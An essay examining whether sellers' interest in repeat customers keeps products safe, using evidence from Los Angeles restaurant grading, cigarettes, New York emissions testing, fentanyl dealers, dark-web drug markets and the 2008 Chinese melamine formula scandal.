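Ho and colleagues designed a trial of grading in Seattle, but found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness vary so much by chance that it would be hard to detect even a 20% fall. To understand why Los Angeles had looked so different, they reproduced the original result and then extended the hospital data from five years to most of 1983 to 2009. The longer record shows a large salmonella outbreak across southern California that peaked around 1994, so illness in Los Angeles was falling well before the county introduced grade cards. They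 also applied the original method to other southern Californian counties and found almost the same "effect of grading", although none of those counties had changed its grading.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They still found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but an insignificant one compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Chains could have raised their standards across the region, for instance, but the outbreak seems a simpler explanation. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues warned that better methods can't reliably detect even a substantial effect in these data. The 20% figure is therefore unsupported, but nobody has shown that grading didn't improve health.

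Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the finding on scores is now weaker. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to answer the objection that inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Without that evidence, more generous scoring may explain part of the rise in scores.

The most important result for the repeat-customer incentive is that before hygiene cards appeared in their windows, Los Angeles restaurants that became dirtier did not lose measurable business, despite having plenty of regulars and competition. The likely reason is that diners could neither see into the kitchen nor trace an illness to a meal. Food poisoning can take days to appear, by which time the victim has eaten in several places, and a dirty kitchen makes nobody ill on most nights. Unlike taste, which diners learn by eating, the cleanliness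 of a kitchen is closer to a credence quality, which customers can't judge even after buying. Diners did respond to cleanliness once they could see the cards. Similarly, *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning.

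Still, some restaurants kept cleaner kitchens than others before anyone posted grades. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, and that the strength of reputational incentives varied with the number of repeat customers in an area, for both chain and independent restaurants. A summary in the magazine *Choices* reports that chains had better average hygiene than other restaurants, and that franchised branches were dirtier than company-owned ones. Franchise owners, like apple growers who share a name, are tempted to rely on the reputation that others maintain.

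It is slightly odd that regular customers mattered if revenue didn't respond to hygiene scores. Perhaps diners notice a restaurant's general standard over the years but not changes between inspections, or perhaps chains set strict rules because one outbreak could empty all their branches. Either way, the incentive was real but not enough, since grade cards still brought a significant improvement. All of these restaurants had also been subject to inspection from the start.

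### Cigarettes

Tylenol, cars, airlines and restaurants were all subject to regulators and courts as well as customer pressure, so their records don't show what the repeat-customer incentive achieves alone. The American cigarette market comes closer to isolating that incentive. Congress left tobacco out of the 1972 law that set up the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the FDA had no lasting authority over cigarettes until 2009. Smokers began suing in 1954, but the companies paid almost nothing in damages until the late 1990s. For most of that time, the main legal constraints were taxes, a warning label from 1966 and a ban on television and radio advertising from 1971.

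The cigarette companies had about as much future business to protect as any seller. Buyers came back every day for decades, profit margins were high, and the brands were among the most famous in the world. In January 1954, after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies made the repeat-customer argument themselves. They published a statement in more than 400 newspapers calling their customers' health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

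Nearly all the other conditions failed. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, so a smoker who felt fine at 40 still knew very little about the harm to come. It was also hard to link the disease to cigarettes, because most smokers never get lung cancer and some people who never smoked do. Epidemiologists could see the pattern across thousands of people, but smokers could not see it from their own experience. Richard Doll, Richard Peto and colleagues followed male British doctors for 50 years from 1951 and found that those who kept smoking died about ten years earlier on average than those who never started.

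Switching brands was easy but did little to protect smokers, since every brand carried much the same risk. Quitting was hard because of nicotine. In 2015 about two thirds of American smokers said they wanted to stop, and over half tried, but only about 7% managed it that year. Nicotine also made the incentive to keep customers work against them, because smokers inhaled it along with the tar that killed many of them. The companies knew that nicotine kept customers coming back. Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential 1963 memo that the firm was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies still told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

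A seller loses little money when its product kills customers slowly. Suppose a smoker starts at 20, buys the same amount every year and dies at 70 instead of 80. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the ten lost years make up less than 4% of what the smoker was worth to the company at the start. A safe cigarette that was much easier to give up would cost the company far more, about a third of the customer's value if the average smoker quit at 40.

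Tobacco companies had to replace smokers who died, and they planned for it. A 1984 internal R.J. Reynolds report called younger adult smokers "the only source of replacement smokers" and warned that the industry would decline without them. Nearly nine in ten American adults who smoke daily first tried a cigarette by age 18, so most replacement smokers started before they could judge what they were agreeing to.

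Smokers at first reacted to bad news about cigarettes, and consumption per American adult fell by nearly a tenth between 1952 and 1954. Companies responded to this pressure with filters and, later, "low-tar" brands instead of a safer product. In the 1950s, Lorillard advertised that its Kent cigarettes offered the greatest health protection, but for several years their filter contained a particularly dangerous form of asbestos. Smokers of low-tar brands inhaled more deeply or smoked more, and got little or no benefit. Because smokers couldn't measure how dangerous a cigarette was, companies could compete on how safe it seemed. Consumption rose again and peaked in 1963.

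The argument that smokers knowingly took a risk for pleasure, as people are entitled to do, has some force for adults who took up smoking late in the twentieth century. In surveys from the 1980s, smokers put the chance of getting lung cancer from smoking well above the scientific estimates. The argument is much weaker for someone who started at 15 in 1950, and knowing the risk of cancer is different from knowing how hard it will be to stop. It also doesn't excuse the companies' conduct. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had spent decades deceiving the public about addiction and the health effects of smoking.

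The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in the early 2020s. Researchers can't fully separate the causes, but most of the pressure came from outside the buyer-seller relationship: the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, higher taxes, limits on advertising, smoke-free workplaces and eventually lawsuits. Studies in rich countries typically find that a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 4%. Buyers did leave, which is a kind of market discipline, but millions died in the meantime. Philip Morris, which made Marlboro, still earned investors the highest return of any company in the original S&P 500 index between 1957 and 2003.

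### Emissions tests

Cigarettes harmed the people who bought them, whereas a lenient vehicle emissions test benefits the customer and leaves other people to breathe the pollution. New York State licenses private garages to decide whether a car is too dirty to drive, and most of those garages also repair cars. During the years studied in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), the state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Repair work was worth far more, since an owner could easily spend over $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs, and garages typically kept about half of that as gross margin.

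Drivers want their cars to pass. Bennett and colleagues found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. They then examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 and found that garages with more competitors within 0.2 miles were more likely to pass a car, after allowing for its make, model, age and mileage and for the area. For each extra competitor, about one in 100 of the cars that should have failed passed instead.

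That is a small effect, and busy areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the study included several checks. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. The effect appeared in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but not in newer ones. The rules for the older cars made it easier to cheat by erasing stored fault codes just before the test, which suggests the effect came from fraud rather than better repairs. New garages, which had no established customers and often closed within two years, responded to competition about four times as strongly as existing ones. Competition made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

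Competition is only part of the problem. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

For drivers, nearly all the conditions that the repeat-customer incentive needs were in place. They learned the result at once, knew which garage had given it and could go elsewhere next time, and the garage could lose years of repair work. This pushed garages to give false results, because those pleased their customers. Adam Smith trusted the sterling mark on silver, but a mark is less reliable when the tester depends on the goodwill of the silver's owner. Anyone who gives advice for a living faces a milder version of this problem, and so does a company whose chatbot tells people things they would rather not hear.

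In 2010, New York's regulator carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the testing stations, suspended 109 licences and revoked 66.

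## Why do drug dealers sell products that kill their customers?

Illegal drug dealers face no inspections or lawsuits from injured buyers, but many have regular customers, some of whom buy several times a day. If repeat-customer incentives alone could keep products safe, these regulars should be fairly well protected. American overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in the 12 months to August 2023, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026). Most of those who died had taken fentanyl, a synthetic opioid around 50 times as strong as heroin.

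### Dealers who look after their regulars

Sandy, who used heroin in Providence, Rhode Island, bought it from a small-scale dealer whom researchers call Eric. Eric saw a television report about someone who had overdosed on fentanyl in a local car park and recognised the person as one of his customers. Sandy said he rang her, told her to throw away what he had just sold her, and offered to replace it at a discount. She said of dealers like him, "They need you for that money. And they don't want you dead."

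For *The protective effect of trusted dealers against opioid overdose in the U.S*, Carroll, Rich and Green surveyed and interviewed 92 people who used opioids in Providence in 2016 and early 2017. Of the 51 who talked about their suppliers, 50 had one main dealer they preferred. One man in his 60s thought dealers would "sell rat poison if they think you'll buy it", but most of the others said their main dealer warned them about fentanyl or avoided selling it. One woman's dealer had obtained naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, from her, and he phoned her for help when a man overdosed at his home.

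Rural drug users tell similar stories in *Strategies used to reduce harms associated with fentanyl exposure*. A man in Wisconsin recalled his dealer hesitating over a sale and saying "I don't want you dying on me", but the dealer kept selling him heroin.

These interviews show that many users trusted their dealers and chose them partly for safety, but they can't show whether the dealers did what their customers believed. One man in Providence was certain that his dealer threw away any batch containing fentanyl, but had no idea how the dealer could tell. Another said that his dealer tested the heroin with a chemical, but he had never learned its name. Fentanyl test strips didn't become widely available to drug users in Rhode Island until 2018, more than a year after the interviews ended. The only methods anyone could describe involved tasting. One woman received free samples to try new stock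 for her dealer, which gave his other customers some protection but put her at risk.

The study could not include people who died from a dose their trusted dealer had sold them. Four regular heroin users joined from a hospital emergency department after surviving an overdose, and all four had got their heroin from a less familiar source than usual. That fits the idea that a main dealer is safer, but four people is a very small sample, and someone who has just overdosed may be quicker to suspect a stranger's product than a friend's. Most participants also came through services such as needle exchanges, so they may have been unusually careful in other ways. *Mini-review*, a 2025 review of the field, describes Carroll and colleagues as having observed a relationship between trusted dealers and lower risk, but 51 interviews without a comparison group are not enough to support that claim.

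Better evidence comes from Indianapolis, where Bradley Ray and colleagues (2023) mapped police drug seizures against later overdoses. In the week after police seized opioids, about twice as many people as expected died of overdoses within 500 metres of the seizure. Customers who lost their usual dealer may have bought from someone they didn't know, or may have lost some of their tolerance after a few days without the drug. Either way, interrupting the supply seems dangerous, as Carroll and colleagues had warned.

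So some dealers probably protect their regular customers out of self-interest, affection or both. But deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years, according to *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026).

### Who chose fentanyl, and what they saved

Fentanyl first reached American heroin users as a cheap adulterant, mixed in without their knowledge, and later replaced heroin altogether, according to *Causes and Consequences of Illicit Drug Epidemics* (Moore and Pacula, 2021). RAND Corporation researchers estimated in 2019 that importers paid about a hundredth as much for fentanyl as for heroin of equivalent strength. In Shapiro's formula, the quality premium grows with the money a seller can save by cheating, and few legal businesses could save 99% on their main ingredient.

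Most of this saving went to people who never met a user. An importer sells to dealers, who sell to smaller dealers, and so on down to someone like Eric. If one user dies, the importer loses a tiny fraction of one dealer's orders. Carroll and colleagues report a well-established view among researchers that suppliers introduced fentanyl in response to changes in the heroin market, and that users had not asked for it.

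When fentanyl arrived in Washington, D.C., around 2014, patients at a methadone clinic thought they were buying their usual heroin. Cartels and major distributors had begun mixing in fentanyl, and "even the local dealers were unaware", according to *Why Fentanyl Deaths Are Falling* in The Free Press. In Providence, friends often supplied each other with little thought of profit, which put users another step away from whoever mixed the drugs. Eric had the strongest reason to keep Sandy alive, but he learned from the television news what he was selling, and the people who knew what was in it had never heard of her.

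Wholesalers would also lose money by switching to a less deadly drug. An essay in Small Wars Journal considers whether Mexican cartels might replace fentanyl with tramadol. Because tramadol is a much weaker opioid, they would have to smuggle more of it or charge higher prices to keep their margins.

### Would a dealer who knew stop selling it?

Even a street dealer who knows the drugs contain fentanyl may earn more by selling them. Suppose the dealer makes a profit of $10 a day from each regular customer. Half of the regulars leave each year because they go to jail, enter treatment, move away or find another supplier, and another 2% die. A regular then lasts just under two years on average and brings in about $7,000. If stock containing fentanyl raises the profit to $12 a day, deaths would have to rise from 2% to more than 12% of regulars a year before the dealer earned less from each one.

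Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, compare roughly 70,000 fentanyl deaths in 2022 with an official survey's estimate that 816,000 people used fentanyl in 2023. Those figures imply that about 9% of users died in a year. Midgette and Reuter think the survey missed a great many users, so the true rate was almost certainly lower.

The dollar amounts in this example are invented, but the example shows why the length of the relationship matters. If only a tenth of the regulars disappeared each year, a rise in deaths from 2% to 4.4% would eliminate the dealer's extra profit. A dealer whose customers have been coming for years therefore has much more reason to be careful than one who sells to passers-by. This matches what people in Providence said about their main dealers and the strangers they turned to when those dealers didn't answer the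 phone.

Buyers turned to strangers because of addiction. Someone in withdrawal can't wait a day for a safer supplier. A participant in *Just another thing for me to stress off of* said that "if you're heroin sick you're not going to take the time to test it". Most of the buyers in Providence kept several dealers' numbers for this reason, although nearly all of them thought their second-choice dealer was riskier. As with cigarettes, the addiction that brought buyers back also contributed to the harm.

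Some users also came to want fentanyl, either because they liked its strength or because heroin no longer had much effect on them. Sandy's partner said the couple had often asked their dealers for it and been refused. Another man nearly overdosed because the friend who bought for him preferred fentanyl and lied about what it was. A dealer who refuses to sell fentanyl on principle will lose some customers to dealers who sell it. Police and journalists have reported users seeking out a batch that had caused an overdose, because the overdose proved it was strong. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, but if this happens at all often, news of a death can attract customers.

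### Why one safe purchase says little about the next

Market discipline depends on buyers learning something from their last purchase. A diner who has eaten safely at a restaurant for years has fair evidence that next week's dinner will be safe. A fentanyl user has much less evidence about the next dose, because the drug's strength varies so widely. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in Los Angeles of samples that people expected to contain fentanyl. Fentanyl made up less than 0.1% of some samples and nearly 70% of others, with a median of 10%.

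Midgette and Reuter report that a University of North Carolina laboratory, which has analysed more than 23,000 street samples, attributes overdose risk more to variation in strength than to average strength. A person used to a weak supply can die from one unusually strong batch. Uneven mixing creates the same danger within a batch, so two people can buy from the same bag and only one of them survives. Test strips don't solve this problem, because they detect fentanyl without measuring how much is present. They tell a dealer or user very little in a market where nearly everything contains some fentanyl.

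Customers also struggle to work out who sold them the dangerous dose. A 56-year-old man quoted in *Just another thing for me to stress off of* described his group "backtracking" after an unexpected exposure to fentanyl, trying to remember which seller to avoid. Many users buy from several people, share with friends and take more than one drug. A post-mortem can identify the drugs in someone's body but not the dealer who supplied them. Users may also blame themselves. Four of the people Carroll and colleagues recruited in hospital used opioids only occasionally, and all four blamed their overdoses on their own poor decisions.

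The law gives anyone who suspects a bad batch a reason to keep quiet about it. Since 2018, dealers in Rhode Island have faced a possible life sentence if a customer dies. When Eric called his customers, he was in effect announcing that he had sold fentanyl to a man who nearly died. The law could also make dealers more careful, but the threat was remote, since prosecutors had brought only five cases by January 2020.

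Illegal drugs are arguably an unfair test of the repeat-customer incentive. The law stops dealers from printing labels, building brands or hiring chemists openly, and it favours strong drugs because they are easier to smuggle. A legal heroin shop would probably kill far fewer people by accident, but it would not remove the harm from dependence. Moore and Pacula trace the opioid epidemic mainly to the overpromotion of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller that Purdue Pharma began marketing in 1996. Large numbers of people became addicted to OxyContin even though it was a legal product of known strength from an identifiable company.

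### Fentanyl in cocaine

Heroin users who unknowingly buy fentanyl at least get an opioid, the type of drug they wanted. Fentanyl in cocaine makes much less commercial sense. Cocaine is a stimulant and fentanyl is a sedative, and people who use only cocaine have no tolerance for opioids, so they are especially likely to die. A dealer who wants to stretch cocaine can use many cheap powders that don't kill anyone.

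The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has said that traffickers mix fentanyl into other drugs to increase addiction and profits. If so, traffickers adulterate drugs because they want repeat customers. This isn't impossible, since an indifferent wholesaler might accept some deaths to gain more dependent buyers. But cocaine, for example, would have to contain fentanyl fairly reliably to keep those buyers coming back, and drug-checking services have found fentanyl in only a minority of cocaine samples.

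Contamination explains this patchy pattern better. Many dealers handle both drugs, often on the same table and scales, and a small residue of fentanyl can be dangerous to someone without tolerance. Dealers also mistake one powder for another. In June 2016, 12 people in New Haven, Connecticut, overdosed on what they believed was cocaine, and three of them died. Laboratory tests showed that the powder was mostly fentanyl, which no dealer who wanted repeat customers would knowingly sell to cocaine users.

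We can't tell from death records how often each of these things happens. Midgette and Reuter note that most fentanyl overdoses in recent years have also involved stimulants, and they think many of those who bought methamphetamine didn't know it contained fentanyl. But many people take an opioid and a stimulant together on purpose, and a death certificate doesn't record what the person meant to take. Most likely, carelessness accounts for most of the fentanyl in cocaine, and suppliers higher up the chain add some deliberately, though nobody can measure how much.

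A seller's good intentions don't protect customers from someone else's carelessness. Filter's *Why Drug Dealers Are an Under-Utilized Anti-Overdose Resource* describes a man in his 20s who began to cry at a Michigan music festival when a test showed fentanyl in the cocaine he had been selling. He had bought it from someone he had known for years, whose drugs had always been good. His customers had probably trusted him for the same reason. In *Barriers to, and Facilitators of, Checking Drugs for Adulterants*, one participant thought crack cocaine was "a lot more safer" because people buy it from reliable sellers who are loyal to their customers. Another, who had used drugs for 38 years, said he would stop if dealers put fentanyl in cocaine, but as far as he knew they didn't.

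### Drug sellers with ratings

Since about 2011, people have also bought drugs on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides users' locations. Its markets look much like eBay. Each seller has an account name, a sales history and ratings from past buyers, so buyers know which account sold them the pills and can warn others. Switching to another seller takes a few clicks. If street drugs were unsafe mainly because buyers have poor information, online drugs should be much safer.

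Ratings affect sellers' behaviour. V. Bhaskar, Robin Linacre and Stephen Machin (2019) analysed more than 1.5 million online drug sales and found that buyers rarely left bad ratings, and that sellers who received them lost sales and were more likely to leave the market. Lukas Norbutas, Stijn Ruiter and Rense Corten (2020) found that repeat buyers on one such market relied mostly on their own experience and returned to sellers who had treated them well, while other people's ratings mattered more for a first purchase. After a bad experience, buyers tended to leave the market rather than retaliate, so later customers didn't always get a warning.

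Laboratory tests suggest that many online sellers sent what they advertised. Fernando Caudevilla and colleagues (2016) reported on 219 samples that dark-web customers sent to Energy Control, a Spanish drug-checking service. In 91% of them, the main ingredient matched the listing. The tests found no adulterants in the MDMA or LSD, but about 40% of the cocaine samples contained levamisole, an animal deworming drug that can destroy a person's white blood cells. Buyers chose which samples to send, so the results may not represent the whole market.

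Damien Rhumorbarbe and colleagues (2016) bought drugs from three Swiss sellers on a market called Evolution. The sellers described shipping accurately, but the purity of the drugs differed from what the listings promised. Customers can tell whether a parcel has arrived, but few have the laboratory equipment to measure purity.

### The pill seller with excellent customer service

Aaron Shamo, based in Utah, ran one of the larger businesses on AlphaBay, then the biggest dark-web market. He mostly sold counterfeit oxycodone pills, which contained fentanyl instead of oxycodone. *A detailed study of a prominent dark web fentanyl trafficking organization* draws on 5,589 of his transactions, worth just over $2.8 million, and on messages that prosecutors presented at his trial. His sales grew by about 15% a week, doubling every five weeks, until police raided the business in November 2016.

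Shamo cared a great deal about repeat business. He and several of his staff had worked in customer service at eBay. They sent free extra pills to keep buyers happy, and early on they gave samples, which they described as an investment, to people who promised to write reviews. Very few buyers ordered 1,000 pills without first placing a smaller order. Many of the 710 customers in the records came back, although they paid about the same prices as new customers.

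Shamo was much less careful with the drugs themselves. In text messages about a new product, he and one of his staff nearly misunderstood each other about its strength by a factor of 2.5. Prosecutors called the process dangerous "trial and error".

By the time a judge sentenced Shamo to life in prison in 2020, prosecutors had identified 90 of his customers who had died, and confirmed that some had died of overdoses. Dividing 90 by 710 would not give a death rate, because the 710 come from an incomplete set of sales, the deaths occurred over several years, and people who buy opioids online face a high risk of death anyway. Some customers were also dealers, whose own buyers appear in neither number. The jury convicted Shamo on the other charges but, even with police files and expert witnesses, could not agree on whether his pills had killed one particular customer. Other buyers had little hope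 of working that out from a page of reviews.

AlphaBay's ratings mostly measured whether parcels arrived, as its payment system shows. The market held a buyer's money in escrow until the buyer reported delivery. If the buyer said nothing for a set period, such as 14 days, the market paid the seller anyway. About a third of Shamo's sales went through this way, no doubt mainly because people forgot or didn't bother. But if a customer died before leaving feedback, Shamo would also have been paid and received no bad review.

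Buyers could rate delivery, packaging and how strong the pills felt. None of these ratings measures the risk of dying, and stronger pills may be more dangerous. A low risk is also hard to see in reviews, because if one order in 1,000 were fatal, the other 999 buyers could truthfully report that they were fine.

Some buyers may have known what they were getting. Shamo listed the same pills under several names, and ten of them cost about $95 whether or not the listing mentioned fentanyl. Either customers assumed that cheap online oxycodone was really fentanyl, or in 2016 they didn't mind getting fentanyl. For buyers who knew about the fentanyl and wanted it, Shamo's high rating was accurate, because he delivered it.

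By 2018, several dark-web markets had banned fentanyl. Officials at Britain's National Crime Agency thought the sellers and operators mainly wanted to avoid the police attention that fentanyl deaths attracted, rather than to protect customers. If so, the markets became safer partly because of law enforcement.

### Exit scams

A good reputation protects online drug buyers only while the seller wants to keep it. This is true even of theft, which ratings should prevent best because buyers notice it at once. In an exit scam, a seller with excellent ratings takes a last round of orders, often persuades buyers to release payment early, and disappears without sending anything. Klein and Leffler's final-month problem predicts this, and a seller with a better reputation makes more money from the final round.

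Market operators face the same temptation on a larger scale because they hold everyone's escrow. In March 2015 the people running Evolution closed the site and vanished with bitcoin that press reports then valued at about $12 million. AlphaBay's commission on Shamo's sales averaged 2.66%. At that rate, if a typical payment stays in escrow for a week, escrow holds about as much money as the market earns in 38 weeks of commission. An operator who expects to be in prison before then would make more by stealing the escrow than by continuing to run the market.

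Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin found that after Evolution disappeared, sales quickly moved to other markets and kept growing. This suggests that collective reputation is a weak restraint on operators, because one operator's theft did the remaining operators little harm and even brought them new customers. *A detailed study of a prominent dark web fentanyl trafficking organization* notes that sellers are also typically small and short-lived, and treats Shamo's business as relatively long-lasting at little more than a year.

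### Why deaths fell after 2023

American overdose deaths have fallen by about 40% since the 2023 peak, to an estimated 66,937 in the 12 months to April 2026, by Dasgupta's count. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, found that among counties with enough published data to tell, deaths fell in 842 and rose in 430 in the year to March 2026. We would expect a national decline if dealers had learned to protect their customers, so it matters what caused this one.

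One explanation is a supply shock, or sudden shortage, of fentanyl. Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues proposed it in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, using government data and Reddit posts. They suggest that Chinese restrictions on the chemicals used to make fentanyl probably caused the shortage. Driscoll (2026), in *Study*, a University of Maryland summary, adds that deaths fell at about the same time in Canada, although its drug policies are very different.

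Vangelov and Reuter report in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?* that the word "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads on a Reddit forum about fentanyl between January 2020 and June 2023. Over the next 16 months it appeared in 143 of 3,993 threads, about 27 times the earlier share.

The supply-shock paper also relied on DEA figures showing that fentanyl powder became less pure from 2023 onwards. Dasgupta and colleagues tested that part of the argument by region. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the DEA's national measure of purity doubled, which should have meant more deaths. The monthly death rate instead fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, and rose only in the West. They also found that consumer price inflation followed overdose deaths more closely than fentanyl purity did, though nobody thinks inflation caused the deaths. The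 DEA changed which seizures it sampled in those years, so the purity figures may not describe what people were buying.

This is a serious problem for the purity evidence, but it doesn't rule out a shortage. Dasgupta and colleagues had only 12 to 15 months of data in each period, so they could easily have missed a real effect. The complaints on Reddit also don't depend on how the DEA collects samples. A shortage probably contributed to the fall, particularly in 2024, but it doesn't explain why some states had already passed their peak in 2021.

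Wider access to naloxone and addiction treatment surely saved lives, but Midgette and Reuter doubt that either changed enough to explain such a large drop. The share of emergency calls in which someone had given naloxone before the ambulance arrived rose only from about 16% to 20% between early 2022 and early 2025, and the number of patients receiving buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, hardly changed. Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock paper, so he isn't neutral between the explanations. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* emphasises that fewer people now use opioids and that fentanyl had already spread almost everywhere. Deaths may also have fallen because so many of the people at greatest risk had already died.

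Deaths began falling well before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, although Czopek (2026) reports that the White House credits border policy and military strikes on alleged drug boats for the decline.

Neither Midgette and Reuter nor Dasgupta and colleagues list dealers' care for their customers among the possible causes of the fall in deaths. Both teams discuss the drug supply in detail, so they would probably have mentioned it if dealers had changed much. Trusted dealers already existed in Providence in 2016, when deaths were rising, so they could explain the later fall only if they had since become more numerous or better at keeping fentanyl away from their customers. Nobody has shown that either happened. Better test strips may have helped some dealers, but those who sell fentanyl still can't use a strip to measure how strong a batch is.

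If sellers' self-interest has made drugs safer, it has most likely done so through more consistent pills. A manufacturer who wants repeat orders has a reason to make every pill equally strong, and counterfeit pills from Mexico seem to vary less in strength than those pressed in the United States. Midgette and Reuter think this may have saved lives. But deaths began to fall before researchers widely reported the improvement, and most illegal fentanyl in the US is still powder.

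Buyers reacted strongly to xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that dealers sold mixed with fentanyl. Xylazine can cause severe skin wounds, and many users dislike its effects. In interviews in two Midwestern cities, 46 of 52 people said they had responded by using less, taking the drug in a different way or stopping altogether, and some users avoided dealers known to sell it. Customers could respond because the harm was visible and appeared fairly quickly. But the share of fentanyl powder containing xylazine still rose from about 20% in early 2022 to almost 40% within two years. If xylazine helped to reduce deaths, it did so because users protected themselves while dealers kept selling it.

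## Why did food and medicine sellers poison regular buyers?

Parents buying baby milk need more every week or so and, unlike drug dealers' customers, can complain to the police, yet sellers have poisoned their children too. Most of these cases involve adulteration, which means adding a cheaper or harmful substance to a product without telling the buyer. One of the largest cases began with watered-down milk.

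### Watered milk and a test for nitrogen

In the 2000s, Chinese dairy companies bought much of their milk from families who kept a few cows each. The farmers took it to a collecting station, which pooled the milk and sold it to a dairy. Adding water gave the station more to sell but diluted the protein, and dairies rejected milk with too little protein.

The standard protein test, the Kjeldahl method, measures nitrogen. Milk protein contains a nearly fixed share of nitrogen, so the laboratory multiplies the nitrogen by 6.38 and reports the result as protein. According to *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder*, the method cannot distinguish protein nitrogen from other nitrogen. Melamine, a cheap industrial chemical used in laminates and tableware, is two thirds nitrogen by weight, so the test counts each gram as about 4.25 grams of protein.

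Suppose a station has 100 litres of milk with 30 grams of protein per litre, and adds 25 litres of water. The protein falls to 24 grams per litre, and the dairy would refuse the milk. Adding about 180 grams of melamine brings the measured protein back to 30 grams per litre. If melamine costs 10 yuan a kilogram and milk sells for 2.5 yuan a litre, the station spends less than 2 yuan on melamine and takes in an extra 62 yuan from the added water.

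*The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), an account by World Health Organization staff, concluded that people at collecting stations had added melamine to diluted milk. Geng Jinping, who ran a station in Hebei province, told police that he started after Sanlu, the dairy he supplied, had repeatedly rejected his milk. Geng was afraid of losing a repeat customer that judged his milk by its nitrogen reading, so he added melamine to raise that reading.

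Pooling protected a station that doctored its milk. If one station in 50 adds melamine and the dairy mixes equal loads from all of them, the melamine ends up 50 times weaker, and a test of the finished powder can't show which station added it. Parents could blame the brand on the packet, but they had never heard of the station. It kept the profit from watering its milk and shared the damage with everyone else who supplied the dairy.

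Gossner and colleagues report that 93% of 40 samples of Sanlu formula taken from children's homes contained melamine, with a median of 1,900 milligrams per kilogram. That much melamine would raise a protein reading by only about 0.8 percentage points, in a powder that is usually 10% to 20% protein. But babies drank the formula at every meal. At the median level in the worst-affected brand, they took in about 40 to 120 times the daily amount that WHO's experts consider tolerable.

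### What Sanlu knew

Sanlu was a state-owned company and China's biggest maker of infant formula. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy cooperative with its own international reputation to protect, owned 43% of it. The Chinese government trusted Sanlu enough to exempt its products from routine inspection. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, few sellers had better reasons to be careful.

Parents began complaining to Sanlu in December 2007 about sick babies with discoloured urine, and the first child died on 1 May 2008. Sanlu found melamine in its products in June. It waited until 2 August to tell the local authorities, according to the official findings that Just Food reported. The Olympic Games opened in Beijing six days later. City officials did not inform the provincial government until 9 September. By then, a newspaper was reporting that 14 babies in Gansu province had kidney stones.

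Fonterra's directors on the Sanlu board also learned of the melamine on 2 August. A timeline in NBR's *Sanlu, DCD, Botulism scare* (2013) shows that Fonterra mentioned it "informally" to a New Zealand embassy official at a social function on 14 August and notified the government in Wellington on 8 September. New Zealand's prime minister said Chinese officials acted only after her government pressed Beijing, according to the Financial Times' *Officials knew of tainted baby milk* (2008).

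Prosecutors said at the trial of Sanlu's managers that the company sold another 813 tonnes of formula containing melamine between 2 August and 12 September, for about 47.6 million yuan ($7 million). That was about 0.5% of its annual revenue of around 10 billion yuan, so the desire for a few more weeks of income doesn't explain its silence well.

Fear of losing customers explains it better. That fear gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but once babies are ill, it becomes a reason to hide the cause. A company that expects to lose everything by confessing can't lose much more by getting caught later, and if it stays silent, nobody might find out. In May 2008 a father in Zhejiang province complained online about Sanlu's formula. The company gave him free formula worth about 2,500 yuan and he deleted his post, which made other customers less likely to learn of his experience.

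China in 2008 was arguably a poor test of market discipline, because editors had been ordered to avoid alarming stories about food before the Olympics. At least one newspaper's reporters learned of the sick babies in July but felt unable to publish the story. With a freer press, parents might well have stopped buying from Sanlu a month or two earlier. They would still have been reacting to harm already done, which the reporters had learned about from hospital doctors.

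By 1 December 2008 the health ministry had screened 22.4 million children and counted 294,000 who were ill. Of these, 51,900 had needed hospital treatment and six had died. The number of ill children is probably too low. In one group of 348 children with stones, only a quarter had symptoms, so most of their parents could not have noticed anything wrong.

Sanlu stopped production on government orders and applied for bankruptcy on 24 December, according to the timeline in Shine. Fonterra wrote off its whole investment. Courts sent several Sanlu managers to prison, including its chairwoman, who received a life sentence. China executed Geng and a man who had made and sold melamine powder for use in milk. Customers would surely have left Sanlu anyway, but the state closed it before anyone could see how quickly they would leave. In 2010 officials found dozens of tonnes of contaminated milk powder,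 apparently left over from 2008, that somebody had kept to reuse.

### What the scandal cost other dairies

Sanlu was the worst offender, but investigators also found melamine in formula from 21 other Chinese companies. Buyers punished even the companies that had sold clean formula.

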